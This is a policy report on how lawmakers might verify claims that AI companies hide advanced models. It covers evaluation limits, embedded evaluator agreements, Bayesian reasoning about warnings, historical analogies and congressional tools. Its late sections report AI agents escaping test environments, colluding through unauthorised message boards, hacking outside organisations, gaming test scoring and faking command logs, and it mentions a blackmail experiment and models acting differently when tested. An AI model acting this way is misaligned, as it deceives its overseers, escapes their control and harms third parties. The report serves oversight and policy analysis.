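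METR has also evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement, as its list of reports in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* shows. It could do this because anyone can download those models. Outsiders cannot download a model that a company keeps internal, so a checker would need an inventory of the company's models and training runs, and a way to confirm that the inventory is complete.

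The checker also needs tests hard enough to measure the model. Once a model scores 99.9%, a better one can hardly score higher, so ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter could not distinguish Astra from a much more capable successor. ARC Prize is working on new tests and is considering how to evaluate recursive self-improvement. Even a hard test can give an uncertain result. METR ran its own suite of software tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol and warned that the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated some of the model's behaviour.

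An outsider may also fail to get a model to perform at its best, as the ARC-AGI-3 harnesses showed. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, many of its checks relied on assurances from OpenAI. The company confirmed that METR had not missed a technique that would improve the model's performance, and that there was no reason to think the model was especially prone to hiding its abilities. These assurances may well have been true, but a lawmaker who suspects a company of concealment can't rely on its word.

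The science of evaluation has other weaknesses. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about what happens outside the test setting (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Apollo Research notes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. With agents, a checker who looks only at the final result can also miss a serious mistake along the way. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave the example of an agent that books the right flight but does something badly wrong in the process.

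A test score may show that a model could do AI research, but only the company's records can show whether it is doing that research now, and on what scale. METR's guidance recommends analysing how much AI automation is speeding up progress inside a company, and whether its internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught. Both analyses depend on evidence such as logs of the agents' actions, alerts from the systems that monitor them, and figures for how much code and experimental work they produce. For investigating incidents, METR would add interviews with employees and a study of the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

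Records would also be a good way to find a model that a company had left off its list. Removing every trace of the model from computing logs, code and staff messages would take far more work than deciding to leave it out of a testing programme, and more people would have to know about it.

Finally, the checker must be independent of the company in its funding, staff and right to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Company control over publication is harder to avoid, because the details that would support a finding are often trade secrets. METR disclosed that it had tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. Readers can take that condition into account, but they can't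 know what the report would have included without it.

### Government testers

Congress could turn to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, but it was in poor condition by late 2026. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that it receives $10 million a year. In April a new director lost the job within days. The next resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why its reports on AI systems had suddenly stopped.

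Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the AP that CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Under this arrangement, if a member of Congress asked CAISSI about a secret model, the White House might learn the answer first and help decide whether Congress heard it.

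Government testers need skilled staff to design better tests, and they need companies to give them access. Money for running the tests is probably not the main constraint. ARC Prize's most expensive run of Astra cost about $50,000, a tiny fraction of even CAISSI's budget.

The UK AI Security Institute has a strong technical reputation and a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISSI's, but it too has depended on what companies allow. In April 2026 it could not properly test the final configuration of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the safeguards worked, but Transformer objected in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the public had only the company's word for it. OpenAI was about to start selling the model, so it had a commercial reason to cooperate. A company hiding a model would have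 no launch to prepare for, and so less reason to invite the institute to test it.

The institute is part of the British government, so a parliamentary committee could question its officials, but the US Congress could not give it instructions. Unless a law makes testing compulsory, neither government body can require a company to let it examine an unreleased model.

### What Anthropic has delivered

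Embedded evaluators could solve part of this problem, because they work inside a company and don't have to wait for it to send them a model. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

The companies were less generous in the negotiations that followed, at least at first. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff would carry secrets to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not apply to all of its discussions,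 and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but did not seek approval rights over the full text of reports.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Tom's Guide noted that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two already ran a joint business group. That relationship conflicts with an open letter in which a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies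 they assess.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced on 15 October, is much stronger. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design, and METR may tell the public what kind of material was removed and whether it agrees.

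METR was the only evaluator with employee-level access in October. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval. Those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Lawmakers who hear that "independent evaluators" have examined a model should therefore find out which tier they were in.

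Anthropic compared its approach to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound somewhat stronger than it is, since bank inspectors have legal authority and METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

Six people with good access might still miss a hidden project. If a company confined its best system to a few teams, as the AI Futures Project expects, evaluators who see what the risk assessment teams see might know no more about it than those teams do. But Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment. An engineer who knew about a hidden system could tell someone independent in the same building, which may be more useful than access to any single tool.

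### What OpenAI has delivered

OpenAI announced its own version on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, naming Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as promising access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and partly trained models.

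Apollo Research, which has the most detailed assignment, will place six staff inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the safeguards meant to control them in training, tests or internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. They can examine only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), the company selects which employees they may talk to and can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or because it is technically difficult to provide.

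Apollo won some protections. OpenAI may not hide information just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined.

The other assignments are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can choose what to prioritise within that run. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring would require further agreement. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and a longer follow-up is planned for early 2027.

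The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the work but argued that it falls well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors have no access to the company's internal chat, and none will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar complaints. One, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he had watched outside assessors haggle over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly. The three have a dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support their main point. OpenAI describes the programme as a first phase and says it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality.

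The programme would be of limited use to a lawmaker checking a claim of secret AGI, because none of the four assignments is to find out how capable OpenAI's best model is. The assessors may still learn much about this, since METR and Apollo will both work with models that are not on sale. But Zvi notes that Transluce may not share results about internal-only models with the public. Before relying on any of the four assessors, a committee would need to know whether that assessor could privately share findings it could not publish.

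## Whether to act on a warning that is not yet proved

Independent testers depend on AI companies for access, so a lawmaker who hears a warning about secret AGI may have to respond before anyone can confirm or refute it. Policy researchers call this kind of problem an "evidence dilemma". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a large international group of experts, governments that act on limited evidence may adopt ineffective or even harmful policies, while governments that wait may leave society vulnerable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes an earlier edition's warning that waiting could "make mitigation impossible" if AI abilities suddenly leap. If a company hid its progress, the leap would look sudden to outsiders even if it had taken months.

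### The case for acting early

Some of the possible harms, such as a system escaping its developer's control or a few executives using it to seize power, would be very hard to undo. A false alarm is usually easier to correct, since the lawmaker can apologise and Congress can repeal a bad law, though repeal often takes years.

Proof may also come too late, because a dangerous system can look safe until it fails. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine missions before it exploded in 1986. They argue that those successes led engineers to neglect safety warnings. Outsiders could watch the shuttle's launches, but they would know much less about a model that had never left its company, including how often it had nearly caused a disaster.

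The company also controls most of the evidence. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on which technical choices had caused it. They also quote legal advice warning companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A lawmaker who insists on proof may therefore be waiting for records that the company has good reason not to create.

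Industries have exploited a lack of proof before. Casper and colleagues describe how companies facing rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change funded efforts to cast doubt on the harms, then called for more research. They print three quotations without names and invite the reader to guess the source of each. One comes from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed a California AI safety bill. The quotations sound alike, but an honest sceptic of a harmless technology would use much the same words.

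Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that uncertainty can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these produce the missing evidence. Of the 15 measures they propose, the most relevant to secret AGI would make companies register frontier systems with the government whether or not they plan to release them.

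Casper and colleagues also answer two objections. Developers might find the paperwork a burden, but the leading companies have already promised to do much of it. Companies might also fear that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

### The case for waiting

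Lofgren and her colleagues wrote that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047, and said that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Seventeen researchers argued more cautiously that year that a "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence for the risks it addresses. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the seventeen had ties to AI businesses that their article did not originally disclose. The undisclosed ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but its argument could still be right.

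A false alarm also makes the next warning less believable. If a senator had announced in 2023 that OpenAI had AGI, based on the anonymous "achieved internally" post, they would have struggled to get others to take the better-documented complaints of 2024 seriously. Many people who bring warnings also benefit from drama, which can attract investors to a company and donors to a campaign group. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that people send to US regulators, distinguishes "issue advocates", who offer evidence that narrows the choice towards the policy they favour, from "honest brokers", who bring in a range of views. Most people with a warning about secret AGI are likely to be issue advocates.

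Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, are probably the best-known critics of acting on speculative AI risks. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a probability has no authority unless the forecaster can justify it. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from thousands of past accidents, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting other events. Few participants changed their minds during months of debate.

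Opponents of restrictions suspect that estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles giving a high estimate has become a sign of commitment. Opponents argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a guess that reasonable people can reject.

This objection applies less to warnings about secret AGI than to warnings about extinction. A warning that a company has a certain model today is about the present, and someone with enough access could check it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful if the forecaster defines the milestone clearly.

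The other main argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is about what governments do once they are alarmed. The paper calls an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post any information about bomb-making online. The federal government also tried to control encryption, which it feared would help criminals, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

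In both cases the government tried to restrict something that the public was already using or could easily use. An order to stop work on a model that only its developer can use would affect the public less, at least at first. If the danger were loss of control, the order would also restrict the company responsible for it. It would still be precautionary, and if the president issued it under emergency powers, it would bypass Congress.

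Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which means strengthening defences across society, for example by helping hospitals and power grids find flaws in their software and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. The advantage is that a lawmaker could support all of this without deciding whether the warning was true. But better-defended hospitals would do little about a system that had deceived its own developers, or about executives who planned to misuse one.

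They also doubt that restrictions would work for long, because foreign governments can match the leading models within months. *AI is not normal technology* rejects their view of AI but says their policy conclusions may be correct. It adds that the West must not slow its defensive work while adversaries speed up their offensive work. If the hidden model were far ahead, an American halt could give up that lead. Supporters of early action can reply that a company might lose control of the model before any rival caught up.

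Uncertainty is not always a reason to wait. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's first essay pointed out that if forecasts of the risk are so unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. The reader agreed that governments should choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, but asked whether those policies shouldn't also help if the risk were high.

There is more agreement between these papers than their titles suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan support transparency and auditing requirements, and Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify delaying strict limits. They disagree mainly about expensive measures, such as stopping a company's work.

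### A worked example

A small calculation helps show why the size of the step matters so much. Its numbers are all invented and are not estimates of how likely a secret AGI is.

Suppose a lawmaker thinks there is a 1% chance that a company is hiding AGI, and an engineer then sends a message saying that it is. The lawmaker judges that such a message is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. For example, an engineer might send one in 20% of cases where a company was hiding AGI and in 2% of cases where it was not.

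Of 10,000 companies in this position, 100 would be hiding AGI, and 20 of those would produce a message. The other 9,900 would produce 198 messages. So 20 of the 218 messages, or about 9%, would be true. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, gives the same result. The odds start at 1 to 99, and the message multiplies them by ten, to 10 to 99.

If a second, independent source sends an equally strong message, the odds become 100 to 99, or about 50%. "Independent" means that the second person would not have written merely because the first did. Two engineers on different teams who had each seen the test results might qualify. If the second source had only heard the story from the first, the second message would be about as likely whether the claim was true or false, and the probability would stay at about 9%. If the sources partly overlapped, the second message might double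 the odds, raising the probability to about 17%.

The calculation also shows that false alarms make a warning weaker evidence. If mistaken or attention-seeking engineers wrote in 10% of the cases where the claim was false, instead of 2%, a message would be only twice as likely when the claim was true as when it was false, and would raise the probability of the claim from 1% to about 2%. A company's denial would barely change the probability if the company would issue one whether or not the claim was true.

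Suppose a lawmaker is considering a step that would bring benefit B if the claim is true and do harm C if it is false. If the claim has probability p of being true, the expected benefit is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × C. The expected benefit is larger when p exceeds C/(B + C).

A letter to the company might have a benefit of 100 and a cost of 1, so it is worth sending if the probability that the warning is true is above 1/101, or about 1%. An order to halt the company's work might have a benefit of 1,000 and a cost of 1,000, so it needs a probability above 50%. With these numbers, the lawmaker could justify a letter even before the first message arrived. Two independent messages would barely justify the halt, because they bring the probability to 50.3%.

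The result for the halt depends most on the chosen numbers. The table shows how the probability changes with the lawmaker's starting point.

| Starting probability | After one message | After two independent messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 50.3% |
| 5% | 34.5% | 84.0% |

After two messages, a lawmaker who started at 0.1% would be far from supporting a halt, while one who started at 5% would strongly support it. At a starting point of 1%, raising the cost of the halt by 2%, from 1,000 to 1,020, would reverse the decision. The decision to send the letter is much less sensitive. After one message, the letter would be worth sending even at ten times the cost.

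The benefit of the halt matters even more. Someone who thinks that AGI could end human civilisation might set B at a million. The threshold then falls to 0.1%, and the lawmaker should order a halt before receiving any message. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this sort of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. Someone who expects rivals to build the same system within months might set B at 100, which raises the threshold to 91%. Better information about the company would not settle their disagreement, which is about what a halt would achieve.

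Even the case for a letter depends on the starting probability being roughly right. If the true figure were one in 100,000, two independent messages would raise it to only 0.1%, too low to justify a letter on these numbers. People are bad at telling such small probabilities apart. AI as Normal Technology describes a hypothetical forecaster who is perfect except that he never gives a probability below 1%. By one common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that he was worse than a perfect forecaster. A lawmaker who says "1%" may mean only "unlikely". One in 100,000 would be hard to defend for secret AGI, however, because the leading companies acknowledge having stronger models than the ones they sell.

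Aryeh Englander, a doctoral researcher on AI risk, argued in an exchange with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that a probability of disaster matters only in relation to specific decisions. This is a good reason to do the calculation even with rough inputs. A lawmaker can try a wide range of numbers and see which steps are justified under most of them, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Sending the company a letter with questions usually is, and the reply may provide evidence for the next decision. But the letter could also prompt the company to be more careful about what it writes down.

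### Truman and the Manhattan Project

In 1943, Senator Harry Truman came close to uncovering a secret technology that really existed. He chaired a special committee on waste in defence spending, which could issue subpoenas under a 1941 Senate resolution, according to the Truman Library's *Oral History Interview*. He noticed that the government was putting millions of dollars into something described only as "Expediting Production". Manhattan Project leaders had chosen the label to hide the atomic bomb, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

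In June, the committee began asking about land near Pasco, Washington, where the army was building the Hanford plant to make plutonium. OSTI's *Harry Truman*, a US Energy Department history, recounts that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had Secretary of War Henry Stimson ask Truman to leave the site out of his investigation. Stimson told Truman by telephone that the site was part of an important secret development. Truman dropped the matter on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility, and did not receive a full account until he became president in April 1945.

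Truman could reasonably have inferred from Stimson's request that the site was important, because a secretary of war would hardly intervene in person over an ordinary land purchase. But he could not tell whether the project was worth the money or who was checking it. He trusted Stimson and gave up a line of inquiry that he had the legal power to pursue. That choice was defensible in wartime, when exposing a real weapon could have done enormous harm, but an official hiding waste could have made the same telephone call.

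A few other members of Congress learned more. As the project's costs grew, Stimson and his colleagues briefed the Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, and the chamber's majority and minority leaders in February 1944, and four senior senators in June. The leaders agreed to get the money through Congress without telling their colleagues what it was for, and they kept the secret. They could have refused the funds, but they had no independent scientist to consult and heard only from the people who wanted the money. The briefings did more to protect the project from Congress than to give Congress control over it.

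A company's secret AGI project would differ from the Manhattan Project in several ways. The bomb was a government programme that the president knew about, so an elected official was responsible for it. A private company could not claim the same authority to turn a senator away. It would also spend its investors' money, so an investigator would find no unexplained spending in the federal budget. And Truman was looking for waste and had not been warned that the project might endanger Americans, so he had a less urgent reason to insist on an answer.

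The story is famous partly because the secret turned out to be real. Other officials have surely asked lawmakers to stop looking into things that were only embarrassing, but few people remember those cases.

### David Grusch and the hidden craft

In June 2023, David Grusch, a former Air Force intelligence officer, claimed publicly that the US government had secret programmes to recover and study craft of non-human origin, and had hidden them from Congress. He had served on the Pentagon's task force on unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP), the official term for UFOs. His position gave him some credibility, but IBTimes UK's *US Government 'Knows Multiple Alien Species'* (2026) notes that his account came from conversations with people who, he said, had direct knowledge.

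Congress responded quickly. On 13 July, Chuck Schumer submitted an amendment to the annual defence bill that would open the government's UAP records. Three Republicans and two other Democrats joined him, including Marco Rubio and Kirsten Gillibrand (Congressional Record, 2023). Two weeks later, Grusch and two former fighter pilots testified publicly to a House subcommittee. *History made during House hearing on UFOs, UAPs* (Straight Arrow News) quotes Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, as saying, "We're just here to get to the facts." The astronomer Impey (2023) wrote that members hoped to evaluate the claims in a classified briefing, and that the best test would be physical evidence, which nobody had produced.

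A weaker version became law that December. UFOpedia's *UAP Disclosure Act of 2023 (Schumer-Rounds Amendment)*, a page on an enthusiasts' reference site, lists a presidential review board and a 25-year deadline for disclosure among the provisions Congress removed. The law still required agencies to send their UAP records to the National Archives, and it barred spending on UAP activities unless the relevant committees had access to information about them.

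The spending ban is a clever response to an unproven claim. If no hidden programme exists, the ban forbids nothing and has almost no downside. If one does exist, its managers have to choose between telling Congress and breaking the law. A rule requiring AI companies to report any internal model above a certain level of ability would have the same advantage, though someone would first have to define that level.

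Three years of searching have not confirmed Grusch's account. The Pentagon's UAP office, which Congress had created before he came forward, sent lawmakers a historical report that found no evidence of extraterrestrial technology (Roll Call, *No evidence of extraterrestrial technology, report finds*, 2024). The office attributed claims of a secret programme largely to circular reporting among a group of people who already believed in one, so Congress had heard the same source many times, as in the worked example.

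The Pentagon began releasing batches of UAP files in May 2026. Brown's *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files* (2026) reported that by August the office still had no verifiable evidence of extraterrestrial technology, although hundreds of cases remained unresolved. CBS News' *New UFO files show Pentagon contractor planned underground vault for "exotic material"* (2026) describes a November release that included a contractor's plans for storing "exotic material or tissue". The contractor was still seeking the material, so the document is poor evidence that anybody had it.

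The dispute continued in June 2026, when Grusch appeared beside members of both parties at the Capitol and said the government knew of "several" alien species. He gave no evidence at the event, according to Fox News' *UFO whistleblower claims billions in secret spending hidden from Congress*, and the Pentagon has consistently disputed such claims. Representative Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, complained that the more questions members asked, the more the agencies pushed back. NewsRadio WFLA's *Push For UAP Disclosure Comes To U.S. Capitol* (2026) reported that lawmakers were still trying to pass the full disclosure act.

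How much a failed search should count depends on who carried it out. If a search would find a real programme half the time, finding nothing halves the odds that the programme exists. But if the people searching would hide whatever they found, finding nothing is very weak evidence. Grusch's supporters can say that the agencies control the files. *Department Of War Denies Existence Of Video*, published by Public, an outlet sympathetic to disclosure, makes a reasonable complaint of this kind, since the second volume of the historical report was more than two years overdue. A believer in secret AGI could raise the same objection to any company's denial. Before writing to the company, a lawmaker would do well to decide which answers would count against the warning and who outside the company would have to confirm them.

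Even before any testimony, Grusch's claim was much less plausible than a warning about secret AGI. His claim requires non-human visitors and a cover-up lasting decades, while a hidden AGI would require only that a company had gone further than it admits with a technology it already sells. The same hearing with the same unnamed witnesses should therefore do more to convince a lawmaker in the AI case.

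Time matters more for AI, too. If Grusch is right, the craft have been in storage for decades, and three more years of document requests may not have changed much. By contrast, three years is most of the time between GPT-4's release and the Hugging Face break-in. Congress could also direct its UAP measures at agencies it funds, and it had already created an office to investigate UAP. No federal office has comparable authority to search an AI company for a model the company has not disclosed.

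## How lawmakers obtain information from AI companies

No federal office can search an AI company for a hidden model, so members of Congress have to get the information from the company themselves. The table lists their five main tools from weakest to strongest.

| Tool | Who controls it | What happens if the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | Bad publicity, but no legal penalty |
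| Voluntary briefing | The company, which picks the speakers and the material | No legal penalty |
| Hearing | The chair of the committee or subcommittee | An invited witness can decline, and the chair can go ahead anyway |
| Subpoena | The chair, or the committee by a vote | The committee can ask the full chamber to find the company in contempt |
| Contempt | A majority of the full House or Senate | Prosecution, or a court order to comply |

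### Who can compel an answer

Any member of Congress can send a company a letter without anyone's permission. The power to compel documents and testimony belongs to committees, which the majority party controls, so a minority member who wants to force a company to hand over documents has to persuade the chair or some of the chair's party colleagues. At hearings, the ranking minority member usually picks one of the witnesses, and every committee member gets a turn to ask questions, typically for five minutes in the House. But an executive can legally decline the minority's invitation.

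The reliability of an answer also depends on who asked for it. Knowingly making a false statement in a committee's investigation is a crime, even if the speaker is not under oath. That law probably doesn't cover a misleading reply to a letter from an ordinary member. A publicly traded company still has a reason to be careful, because investors could use a published lie as evidence of fraud.

A 1928 law entitles any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or any five members of the Senate's homeland security committee, to information from federal agencies. Democrats on the House committee, including Casar, could in principle use it to request CAISSI's results on an unreleased model from the Commerce Department without Republican votes. But the law doesn't apply to companies, and the courts have not settled whether members can enforce it against agencies.

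A congressional committee can subpoena test results, computing logs and internal messages, and it does not have to accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold them. The subject must be one on which Congress could legislate, which is easy to show for AI. Knowing what to ask for is harder. A committee can't request a secret model's test results by name if nobody outside the company knows the name, so it would do better to demand a list of all training runs above a certain size, with the current location and use of each resulting model.

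If a company defies a subpoena, the full House or Senate can vote to hold it in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. An individual convicted of contempt faces up to a year in prison. The department might be reluctant to prosecute under a president who opposes restrictions on the industry. The Senate can bypass the department by asking a federal court to order the company to comply, and the House can also vote to sue.

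The Senate last went to court to enforce a subpoena against a private company in its dispute with Backpage, a website for classified adverts. In October 2015, a subcommittee subpoenaed the company's records on how it screened adverts for sex trafficking. The chief executive refused, the Senate voted 96–0 in March 2016 to go to court, and a judge ordered him to comply that August. The documents helped the subcommittee to show that Backpage had been editing adverts to remove words that would have revealed crimes. Lawmakers' strongest tool can therefore uncover deliberate concealment, but the court order came ten months after the subpoena, which is longer than the three to nine months that Kokotajlo guesses usually separate a new AI ability from its announcement.

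### Hearings before any incident

Members of Congress were asking good questions about advanced AI a year before any model was known to have broken out of a company. In May 2025, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, testified to a House subcommittee about trade secrets. According to the text published by CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where she worked, she told members that the government needed to know what the leading American AI companies were building, and to keep track of it, for the sake of national security. She gave equal weight to protecting the companies' secrets and argued that the government could do both, though companies often see the two aims as conflicting because every additional person who knows a secret could leak it. She did not allege that anyone was hiding AGI.

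In June 2025, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing with Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, and two national security experts, Mark Beall and Thomas Mahnken. Most of the hearing was about beating China, but several members raised the risk of losing control of AI. According to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats and asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of one. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI that conducts its own research and development. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, raised an Anthropic experiment in which the company's model, Claude, tried to blackmail an engineer. Clark tried to reassure him, but Dunn said he wasn't sure he felt much better.

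The hearing's format made it hard to get answers. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thezvi went through the hearing member by member and found that Tokuda asked two other questions before the one about superintelligence, which left no time for a reply. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Beall what an international agreement on AI should cover, and time ran out just as Beall reached superintelligence. thezvi also wrote that Clark said many helpful things, but complained that he played down what Anthropic knew.

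Members were mostly reacting to material Anthropic had published, including the blackmail experiment. None of the questions that Transformer quoted asked which models Anthropic already had in its laboratory. But Clark did say that Anthropic expected "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, could be built by late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei had already made similar predictions in public, but the hearing put a date on the congressional record. That date has now arrived, so a member could ask Clark whether Anthropic has built the system he described and, if not, how close it is.

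### Three incidents that came out late

In 2026, lawmakers had much more specific things to ask about. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced a break-in to its systems and said it suspected an autonomous AI agent. On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it did not name, were responsible. OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards to test how well they could hack, and the models found a previously unknown flaw in the company's infrastructure and reached the internet.

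Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, they found that more than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained faked records of the commands an agent had run.

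The unnamed model is probably the best public example of an undisclosed system coming to light by accident. Senator Josh Hawley said it was involved in 95% of the attack activity. OpenAI described it as a prototype never intended for release, so customers and lawmakers might never have heard of it if it had not attacked another company. The incident shows that a company can have a model stronger than its products without outsiders knowing.

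OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own tests two days later, on 23 July. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reported that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs and found three in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic had been testing their hacking skills with an outside company, Irregular, whose test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. The models had been told that they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company had deliberately run them without their usual protections against hacking.

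The earliest of the three breaches happened in April, about three months before Anthropic noticed it. The company published its findings fairly promptly, on 30 July, a week after it started looking. But it could not have told Congress about the breaches in June, even if a member had asked directly, because it didn't yet know about them.

OpenAI did know about the hijacked German website. Its agents had used the abandoned site as a message board for weeks, starting in May, and outside researchers found nearly 20,000 of their posts. Some of those researchers concluded that OpenAI had learned of the site by June and cut off the agents' access. Reuters broke the story on 4 September. According to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*, Reuters also found that the agents had used more than ten other websites for unauthorised messages. This incident is the closest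 of the three to what a warning about secret AGI alleges, because the company apparently knew something alarming about its models and did not disclose it.

No public evidence shows that Congress learned of any of these incidents before the public did. The first became public because the victim noticed the attack, the second because a competitor had owned up, and the third because researchers and journalists investigated.

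### The August letters

The first formal request came from both parties. On 31 July, Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked Altman for a briefing. In their letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they expressed concern that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened. The letter included no deadline or numbered questions. A joint request is harder to ignore than one from the minority because Ogles could follow it with a hearing, but OpenAI would still decide what to show in a briefing.

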